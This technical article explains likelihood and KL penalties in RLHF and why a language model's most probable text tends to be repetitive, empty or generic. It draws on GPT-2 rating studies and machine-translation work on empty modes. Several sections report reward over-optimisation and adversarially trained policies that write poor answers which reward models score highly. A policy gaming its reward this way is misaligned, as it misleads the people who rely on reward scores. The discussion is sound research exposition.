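# Repetitive and generic text under likelihood penalties in reward learning

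## What a likelihood penalty is and what it is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fit language models, including those behind ChatGPT, to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score well. The scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. To keep the model's answers close to ordinary text, designers therefore often add a likelihood penalty, a deduction from the score that grows as a reference language model gives the answer a lower probability.

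A language model's most probable text can be very poor. Such models give high probability to a sentence repeated many times, to an empty reply and to stock phrases that would fit almost any question, so a penalty on improbable text can favour bad answers. Whether it does depends on the exact form of the penalty and on some counterintuitive properties of probability in long sequences.

### How a language model gives a text a probability

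A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. One of those tokens is a marker that ends the text, so stopping has a probability too. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

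$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Such products quickly become too small to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The result is the log-likelihood of the text, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.6 nats.

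No token has a probability above 1, so each further token lowers the log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. A long answer will usually have a much lower total than a short one, however well it reads. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood, here about −1.54 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, so predictable text has low perplexity. Here it is about 4.6, which means the uncertainty at each step is equivalent to choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

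A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A likelihood penalty uses it as the reference for what text is ordinary. In practice, the reference model has often had some extra training on good examples of the task, but it serves the same purpose because that training also teaches it to predict text.

### Why reward scores fail on unfamiliar answers

A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to score answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of posts on the forum Reddit. Their labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers to the labelers' choices on the assumption that

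$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes summaries and the reward model scores them. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable, so over many rounds the policy drifts toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

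People may not like the text a policy drifts toward. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with varying amounts of optimisation against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries in the labelers' view. With more optimisation, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It also happened when the team optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, so the problem is not limited to learned rewards.

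Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the failure to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from answers that the starting model wrote, and reinforcement learning then changes the model that writes the answers. Because the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data, which is generally not the best approximation for the changed model's answers. Ackermann and colleagues show that this mismatch can persist even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers.

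Recent reward models still do badly on out-of-distribution answers, which are answers unlike their training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to produce unfamiliar, poor answers that a target reward model scores highly. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

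A likelihood penalty is used in the hope that text with a low probability under the base model is text the reward model has not learned to score. This is sensible because the answers that people compared came largely from a language model close to the base model, so an answer with a very low probability under the base model would hardly ever have been among them. For example, a base model would normally give a very low probability to random text in the middle of an answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* provides direct evidence for the general pattern.

 

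The 2025 paper calls an answer unsupported if it contains a token with zero probability under the behaviour policy, which is the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. The reward model predicts preferences well on supported answers but struggles on unsupported ones, which become more frequent as training goes on. A likelihood penalty uses the base model as a stand-in for the behaviour policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that standard language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so support measured with a base model has to be a matter of degree, and a penalty that grows smoothly is one way to reflect this.

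The penalty uses likelihood to measure how familiar text is, so it doesn't depend on probable text being good. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often log-likelihood under their supervised models picked the summary that people preferred. On pairs of summaries from their RLHF policies, it agreed with the labelers at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time.

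### Three ways to write the penalty

Write $p_0$ for the base model, $\pi$ for the policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for positive weights that the designer chooses. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is an average over answers that the policy writes. The plainest objective adds the weighted log-likelihood to the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) + \alpha \log p_0(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

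Log-likelihoods are negative, so adding one to a reward lowers it. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used this form to tune a network that writes melodies. They kept a frozen copy of the network after it had learned from data, and at every note they added that copy's log-probability to a reward for following rules of music theory. They called this the "simplest and most naïve way" to bring in what the network had learned, and also tried more elaborate methods.

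The second objective uses the average log-likelihood, so that length alone does not cost an answer anything:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\, r(x,y) + \frac{\alpha}{T} \log p_0(y \mid x) \,\Big]$$

Designers have mostly used this form as a reward for fluency. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) rewards a generated question with its negative perplexity, which increases with the average log-likelihood. *Keep it Simple* (2021) describes a system that simplifies paragraphs, and its reward compares the average log-likelihood of the rewritten paragraph with that of the original. The rewrite gets the full score of 1 if its average is at least as high, and the score falls linearly to 0 at a shortfall of 1.3 nats per token. Making the rewrite more probable than the original does not raise the score further.

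The third objective replaces likelihood with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

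To compute the KL divergence of a policy from its base model, we sample answers from the policy and average the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the base model produces heads 90% of the time and the policy produces heads 50% of the time, the divergence of the policy from the base model is 0.51 nats per toss, or 51 nats over 100 tosses. The divergence of the base model from the policy is 0.37 nats per toss. Because the two values differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense.

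The KL penalty differs from a plain likelihood penalty by the term $\log \pi$ inside the average. This term makes the penalty smaller for a varied policy, because a policy that spreads its probability over many answers gives each of them a low $\log \pi$. Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty both to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and to keep its output near what the reward model saw in training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) emphasize the collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one answer has the highest reward, the best policy under reward alone writes that answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

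The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to apply the penalty in training without summing over all possible answers. At each token, the algorithm deducts $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference's, while the reward model's score normally arrives once, at the end. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a KL penalty of this kind is the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Lambert lists nonsense, sudden switches of language and repeated text among the signs that optimisation has gone wrong.

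A KL budget is a stricter version of the KL penalty. It sets a hard cap on the total KL divergence from the base model over an episode, which is one complete run of the task from the prompt to the last token or action. Below the cap, the policy receives no penalty for departing from the base model.

### The likeliest sequence and the ordinary one

A very probable text can be strange, just as a very probable sequence of coin tosses can be. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row. This sequence is the mode, the single most probable outcome. Its log-likelihood is 100 × ln 0.9, about −10.5 nats, and its probability is about 0.003%.

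A typical run of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about ten tails. Each tail in place of a head lowers the log-likelihood by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so a sequence with ten tails has a log-likelihood of about −32.5 nats and is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for about 13% of the probability. Sequences with between seven and thirteen tails account for about 76%.

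MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, prints fifteen random samples from an equivalent source. They contain between 7 and 16 of the rarer symbol, with log-likelihoods from about −26 to −46 nats, and none is near the mode. MacKay uses such samples to introduce the typical set, which consists of the sequences whose log-likelihood is close to the source's average. Together these sequences hold nearly all the probability. With the tolerance he chooses for 100 tosses, the set includes every sequence with one to nineteen tails, which account for about 99.8% of the probability, and narrowly excludes the all-heads sequence. MacKay warns that "close" is a loose word. A sequence with seven tails is about 530,000 times more probable than one with thirteen, though both are typical.

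The gap grows with length. Over 1,000 tosses, the all-heads sequence has a log-likelihood of about −105 nats, while the average is −325 nats with a standard deviation of only about 21.

All heads would turn up in about one in 38,000 samples of 100 tosses, and in practice never in samples of 1,000 tosses. A reward model trained on such samples would learn almost nothing about the one sequence that a plain likelihood penalty penalizes least. So although low likelihood is decent evidence that a text is unfamiliar to the reward model, very high likelihood is no evidence that it is familiar.

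The most probable text under a language model can be quite unlike anything the model normally writes. Similarly, all heads is the most probable sequence from a coin biased toward heads, but it rarely occurs in a long series of flips. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's odds change with every token, and its most probable text need not be the equivalent of all heads. Human ratings of text rise with likelihood up to a point and then fall, a finding known as the likelihood trap.

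Degenerate text is text that is probable under a model but useless to a reader. Suppose someone asks why bread dough rises. A repetitive answer would be "The dough rises because the dough rises because the dough rises". An empty answer would contain only the end marker. A generic answer would be "There are many factors to consider, and it depends on the situation", which would fit a question about mortgages equally well. A template answer would be "Thank you for your question. Please visit our help page for more information", a form so common in the training data that nearly every token after the first few words is predictable.

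## Human ratings of GPT-2's most likely text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) named the likelihood trap in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. Researchers had already noticed that a language model's most probable text tends to be poor. Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to have people rate text at every level of likelihood, which shows where quality stops improving.

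### The rating experiment

The team used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a web article, which the model continued for exactly 30 tokens. The fixed length makes the log-likelihoods comparable, since every extra token would lower the total.

Crowdworkers rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Workers qualified by rating five test continuations correctly or nearly so, and 146 did (the appendix gives 136, out of 550 who tried). For the likelihood curve, the team picked 100 continuations across a wide range of log-likelihoods and averaged the ratings over groups of five with similar log-likelihoods.

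Human ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09, then fell. Over 30 tokens, that value averages about −1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7.

One prompt is about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, and their unbeaten start to the 2015 season. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −14 finishes the sentence and then copies the opening of the prompt exactly until it reaches 30 tokens. A continuation at −74 reads like a sports article, comparing the team with the 2010 Falcons and then discussing one of its defenders. A nonsensical continuation begins "mental Tough O'Rourke Tough apology assessment". On another prompt, about a company that directs callers to email, the repetitive continuation has a log-likelihood of −23, the reasonable one −86 and the nonsensical one −229.

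The exact turning point is uncertain because the curve rests on 20 averages and raters often disagreed. When five people rated the same continuations, their agreement on which of two was better had a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The curve's general shape is better supported, because a later group found it again with different raters and a different version of GPT-2.

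### Where samples land and where an optimiser goes

Zhang and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability mass lies above the turning point. The copied Falcons text has a log probability of −14, so it would appear only about once in 1.2 million samples. The exact string of the reasonable continuation is about 10²⁶ times less likely, but there are so many more reasonable continuations than copies of the prompt that a sample is almost always a reasonable one.

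Anyone who judges a language model by its samples will therefore hardly ever see the region where ratings fall. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, however rarely the base model would write it. If a designer adds 0.05 times the log-likelihood to the reward, copying the prompt gets three points more from that term than the reasonable continuation does. On a reward model's scale, a three-point lead means a 95% chance of winning the comparison. The reward model would have to score the copy more than three points lower than the continuation to outweigh this, but its training data would contain almost no such copies.

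Zhang and colleagues suggest that such poor text ends up with high likelihood because of how language models are trained. Training raises the probability of the text in the training set, which pushes good text toward high likelihood but puts much less pressure on the model to keep bad text from getting high likelihood too.

### What a search for probable text finds

A year earlier, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had shown in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* what happens when a program searches for probable text. They used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by every possible next token, and retains only the most probable results at each step. Beam search with a single partial text is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

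Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with the same size of GPT-2. Given a prompt about scientists discovering unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced a sentence about a journal and then kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. The table gives some of their results, with the negative logarithm of the perplexity in the middle column. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times.

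| Source of the text | Perplexity | Average log-likelihood (nats per token) | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | −1.25 | 8.86% |
| Top 40 tokens | 6.88 | −1.93 | 0.78% |
| Human writing | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.36% |
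| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a sampler can leave a loop at any step. If each token of the loop has a probability of 0.9, the sampler will stay in it for 30 tokens only about 4% of the time, while greedy decoding will never leave. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, so escape becomes less likely as the loop continues, but a sampler usually leaves before then.

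Sampling from the full distribution can also derail a text, because GPT-2's vocabulary includes tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable in a given place but together come up often. On the unicorn prompt, full sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor talking about lunch. The usual remedies favor more likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward tokens that are already likely. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, so the set is larger when more words would fit.

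These figures roughly match the rating curve, though they come from longer passages and different prompts. At −2.52 nats per token, 30 tokens of human writing would total about −75 nats, close to the reasonable Falcons continuation. Beam search would total about −12, close to the copied continuation. Sampling from the top 40 tokens gives almost the same average as the turning point, and loops become common once a lower temperature raises the average past that point.

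Holtzman and colleagues reject the explanation that beam search merely misses excellent text with even higher probability, because human writing has a much lower average probability than the text beam search already finds. They conjecture that the problem arises because people avoid stating the obvious, and so would not write a text in which every word is as predictable as possible. Larger models trained in the same way are therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

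### A cutoff at the top

If text improves with likelihood up to a point and gets worse beyond it, a designer could reward likelihood but forbid text above that point. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a decoding method they called selective sampling.

The method starts from global temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each whole text to the power $1/\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ordinary temperature sampling does this one token at a time, which can give different results. Suppose the first word is equally likely to be A or B. A leads to two complete texts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. At $\tau = 0.5$ the global version chooses A 58% of the time, because squaring favours the 0.4 text. The ordinary version still chooses A 50% of the time, because it uses only the first word's probabilities at that step.

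Of all distributions with a given entropy, a measure of how varied the samples are, the global version has the highest average log-likelihood. It is therefore what one would get from a perfect optimiser that rewards probable text and varied text together. Computing it directly would mean adding up over every possible text. Selective sampling avoids this by drawing ordinary samples and keeping only some of them. With $c$ as the cutoff on log-likelihood, it throws away every sample above $c$ and keeps any other sample $y$ with probability

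$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{e^{c}}\right)^{1/\tau - 1}$$

At $\tau = 0.8$, for example, a sample at the cutoff is always accepted, and one 16 nats below it is accepted about 1.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues set the cutoff $c$ to the turning point, −58.09.

They compared selective sampling with temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling on 48 prompts, at five settings each. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations, which gave more than 38,000 paired comparisons. Nucleus sampling did best when the settings favoured quality over variety. Selective sampling consistently did worse than the other methods, even though its cutoff excluded text in the likelihood trap.

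Using the same cutoff for every prompt caused part of the trouble. For some prompts almost every sample fell below −58, but for others the cutoff removed nearly half and left the worse ones. The figure of less than 0.5% therefore cannot hold for every prompt. The right cutoff presumably depends on how easy the next 30 tokens are to guess. It also depends on length, since a good reply of ten tokens could easily have a total above −58. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cutoff that varies with the prompt, but they did not test one.

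In a further experiment, the team paired samples from several decoding methods with samples drawn directly from the model that had the same total log-likelihood, and asked workers which was better. Workers clearly preferred the samples from ordinary temperature sampling at 0.7, but the results for the other methods were less clear. Continuations with equal likelihood can therefore differ reliably in quality, and a score based only on total log-likelihood cannot distinguish them, wherever the designer sets the cutoff.

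The cap in the *Keep it Simple* reward is milder. It bases the limit on the input and removes the incentive to write ever more probable text, but a repetitive rewrite would still get the full fluency score.

### Information per word

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the rise and fall based on information theory. The information in a message is its negative log-probability, so predictable text carries little information and surprising text carries a lot. Text with too little information is dull and text with too much is hard to follow, so Meister and colleagues expect natural text to carry close to the average amount of information for the language, which is the entropy of its distribution.

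To test this, the researchers used a range of decoding methods to generate stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, a model built for rewriting text. Five annotators scored each of the more than 3,000 texts. The researchers also drew 100 samples from the model for each prompt to estimate the average information.

In both tasks, the information content of human-written texts tended to fall near the model's average. For stories, the best-rated machine texts did too, while the worst-rated ones mostly carried much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the average had significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range. However, fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than texts in that range, so the study barely tests whether ratings also fall when text is too unpredictable.

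A model's typical output is not always good. GPT-2's unrestricted samples are typical of the model by construction, yet workers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues rated them very low. The turning point in the ratings was also at a likelihood well above that of human writing. How natural a typical sample looks depends on how well the model has learned the language.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, acknowledge this and apply the idea to each word instead of the whole text. An average over a whole sentence can look normal when extremely predictable words in the second half offset a nonsensical word in the first, though natural sentences don't balance out this way. They hypothesize that each word carries about as much information as one would expect at that point. They checked this on human writing from three generation tasks and found that the gap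 between actual and expected information clustered around zero.

Their decoding method enforces the pattern. At each step it computes the entropy of the next-word distribution, ranks the words by how close their information is to that entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.97 nats, the most likely word carries 1.20 nats of information, and each of the others carries 2.30. The others are closer to the entropy, so with a share of 0.5 the method draws from five of them and leaves out the most likely word. If one word had a probability of 0.97, it would be the closest, and the method would keep it.

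The gains were modest. On stories, raters scored every method between 4.09 and 4.15 out of 5, with human writing at 4.12 and a standard error of 0.02. Locally typical sampling repeated itself less than most settings of top-k and nucleus sampling. On summaries, beam search scored highest at 4.35, compared with 4.31 for human-written summaries, although its perplexity was 1.39 against 10.29 for the human ones. The differences are small, but they show that very probable text need not be bad. A news article restricts what a summary can contain, whereas a story prompt leaves almost everything open, so the likelihood trap probably matters most for open-ended requests.

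### Evidence from current models

GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the human-rating curve on current base or instruction-tuned models. Several recent studies are similar but measure something else.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) relates the quality of human-written text to its likelihood across 64 combinations of model and dataset. Quality peaked at a moderate likelihood in 22 of them and had no significant relationship with likelihood in 28. Because people rarely write in loops, human-written text can't test how quality changes at the highest likelihoods.

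*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that very low likelihood is a good sign of a wrong answer to maths and common-sense questions. It recommends using likelihood to filter out bad answers rather than maximising it. The experiment accepted every answer above a threshold and rejected the rest. Accuracy fell once the threshold passed −1.0, but a threshold that high would also reject many correct answers, so the drop is not evidence that the most probable answers are bad.

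Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) study models after RLHF in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. The ideal policy under a KL penalty gives each text a probability proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Large batches of its samples have nearly the same average log-probability under the policy, so the average of $\log p_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ is also nearly constant. A batch with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the base model. Tan and colleagues also observe this trade-off in openly available RLHF models. They measure quality by the reward model's score, so the result doesn't show what human readers would prefer.

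The closest test on recent models is *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026), which used eight decoding methods on base and post-trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 models and scored the answers for correctness on six benchmarks. Across the questions of a benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. But changing the decoding method or its settings to get more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy, and among different answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to correctness. A likelihood penalty relies on this last comparison, because reinforcement learning can change a model's answers but not the questions. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as formatting rules, more probable answers were less likely to be correct for base models and slightly more likely to be correct for post-trained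 models.

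## Translation models that prefer an empty sentence

Zhang and colleagues gave every GPT-2 continuation the same length, which ruled out one kind of degenerate output, the empty text. When a model can stop at any point, its most probable output may be no text at all. Researchers established this in neural machine translation (NMT), in which a network translates sentences from one language into another.

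### Finding the true mode

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the possible translations of up to 20 tokens outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can score them all. Translation systems normally use beam search, which may miss the model's most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) gives a method for finding it exactly.

The method relies on the fact that each added token lowers a translation's log-likelihood. Beam search first provides a translation with a score of, say, −10 nats. A second search then extends one partial translation as far as it can before trying another, abandoning any whose score drops below −10 because adding tokens cannot raise it. Whenever this search completes a translation with a better score, that score becomes the new threshold. When nothing is left to extend, the best complete translation is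 the mode.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German translation model. The table reports BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
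| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty (the end marker alone) for more than half of the sentences, and almost always for those longer than 40 tokens. Three other network designs had the same problem for 26% to 48% of sentences.

Beam search hid this preference because it discards candidates early. At the first step, the end marker competes with thousands of possible opening words, and a beam of ten drops it unless it is among the ten most likely. Once dropped, the empty translation can't be compared with the full translations, even if they end up less probable. Even a beam of 100 missed the model's most probable output for 53.6% of sentences. Larger beams found more probable translations, but these were too short and BLEU fell. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that a standard translation model needs "just the right amount" of search errors to work well.

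### Why the shorter text wins

Suppose a correct translation has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4 nats, for a total of −12. If the end marker has a log-probability of −8 at the first position, the empty translation is about 55 times more probable than the correct one. But a sampler would produce the empty translation only about once in 3,000 attempts, because its probability is e^−8.

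At −0.4 nats per token, a translation becomes less likely than the empty one once it passes 20 tokens, so the problem is worst for long sentences. The probability of any particular full translation falls exponentially with length, while the empty translation barely gets less likely as the source sentence grows. In a Chinese-to-English model that Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), examines, the empty translation's average probability falls only from about 10 in 100,000 to about 9 in 100,000.

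Forbidding the empty translation doesn't remove the bias toward short ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. When they instead fixed the length to match the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search, on the half of the test set where they could run it. The model's probabilities were therefore a reasonable guide among translations of the right length.

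A plain likelihood penalty has the same bias towards short text, since it also sums log-probabilities. With a weight of 0.1, a 300-token answer at −0.4 nats per token loses 12 points, while an empty answer at −8 nats loses 0.8. The full answer gets the higher total reward only if the reward model scores it more than 11.2 points above the empty one. Even a policy that never gives an empty reply gains by leaving out any sentence that adds less to the reward model's score than it adds to the penalty.

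### Where the empty translation gets its probability

The empty translation has an oddly high probability. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every pair with an empty side from their German–English training data, but with a beam of 512, about half of the model's translations were still empty.

Shi and colleagues trace the preference for empty translations partly to the end marker. A translation model computes the probability of each next token from a vector for the current position and a vector for the token. The end marker has the same vector at every position, so training it to be likely at the end of sentences of every length also makes it slightly more likely at the first position. To test this, they gave each sentence length its own end marker. For German to English, the log-probability of the empty translation fell from −9.41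 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The remaining translations were still only about three-quarters as long as the human ones. The test covered 200 sentences. It did not use exact search, so the true share of sentences whose most probable translation is empty may be higher.

The other explanation is label smoothing, a common training technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. It trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1, and to spread the rest over all the other tokens. In the German-to-English model, this lowered the average log-likelihood of human translations from −0.40 to −0.51 nats per token. At those averages, a 20-token translation would score about −8.0 without smoothing and −10.2 with it. The empty translation scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it would outscore the 20-token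 translation only with smoothing.

Label smoothing is probably the smaller cause. Without it, 43% of the German-to-English translations were still empty. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, also found that it had little effect. They trained translation models on source sentences with the end cut off. The more they cut, the more translations were acceptable. Wide beams produced shorter output as the cuts increased, but samples from the same models had almost the right length throughout, so the bias toward short output was largely confined to the most probable texts.

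Faulty training data can produce a different bad mode. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets, the translation was largely a copy of the source sentence. When they deliberately replaced 1% of the translations in clean data with copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam of 20. With 10% copies, it more than halved for every method except greedy decoding.

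The first word of a copy is improbable because copies are rare, but after about three copied words, the model gives each following one a probability close to 1. A narrow beam usually discards the copy at the first word, whereas a wide beam keeps it long enough for its total log-probability to overtake the others. Ott and colleagues point out that even a perfect model could favor copies in this way. If 1% of the training pairs are exact copies, a perfect model would give the copy a probability of 1%, or −4.6 nats, far above the −12 of the correct translation in the example. Filtering the training data and rejecting outputs that overlap heavily with the source removed most of the damage.

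### Dividing by length

The usual fix is length normalisation, which ranks translations by their average log-likelihood per token. The empty translation has one token at −8, so its average is −8, and the 30-token translation ranks higher with −0.4. When Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on this averaged score, the translations were only 3% longer than the human ones. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search without normalisation.

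Averaging log-probability over tokens creates a bias towards long, predictable text. If a 30-token translation at −0.4 nats per token is padded with 30 more tokens at −0.1 each, its total falls from −12 to −15 but its average rises from −0.4 to −0.25. The same incentive can favour repetition in reinforcement learning.

Dividing log-probability by length also doesn't stop a copy of the input from outranking a correct translation. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) considers a model that copies its input with a probability of one in a billion, or −20.7 nats. The copy is about as long as a real translation, so dividing by length doesn't change their ranking. At −0.4 nats per token, a correct translation of more than 52 tokens scores below the copy on both total and average log-probability.

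Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens also treats all tokens as equally informative. *LBR* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend products, argues that this fails when the model may only write the names of items in a catalogue. If the first half of a name leaves only one possible ending, that ending has probability 1, so it adds nothing to the log-likelihood but still counts in the length.

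### Is the mode worth finding?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the search for the mode, the single most probable translation, rather than the models. This search is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from translation models for English paired with German, Nepali and Sinhala. The samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search output was usually shorter and strayed further from the training data. The empty translation appeared among the samples for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and the test data. In those cases, it made up about 1.2 samples in 1,000.

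For them, the mode is close to arbitrary because it holds so little of the probability. On sentences from outside the training domain, 1,000 samples together covered at most 9.1% of the probability, and for Nepali and Sinhala less than 1%. They suggest choosing the translation that most resembles the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(y^{(s)}, h\big)$$

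Here $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ are samples from the model, $h$ is the sample being considered as the answer, and $u$ measures how similar two translations are. An empty sample resembles none of the others, so it scores badly no matter how probable it is. With 30 samples, the method scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another word-matching score) and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). The method also used METEOR as $u$, which probably inflates its scores.

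Yoshida and colleagues agree that a bad mode doesn't imply a bad model, and they go further than Ott and colleagues in showing how little noise it takes. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely good outputs, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data consists of $M$ equally likely bad ones. A bad output is the mode of a perfectly trained model if

$$\frac{\epsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \epsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

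Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad outputs. Noise has to exceed a third of the data before a bad output becomes the mode, the single most likely output. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and 10 bad outputs, a fraction of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. Noise can also leave the mode better than the samples. If every word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake, samples contain about ten mistakes and the mode contains none.

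They conclude that the mode is worth finding once the bad outputs are out of the way. Instead of the most probable output overall, they look for the most probable one with some property $A$, such as a given length:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p\big(y \mid x, A(y) = a\big)$$

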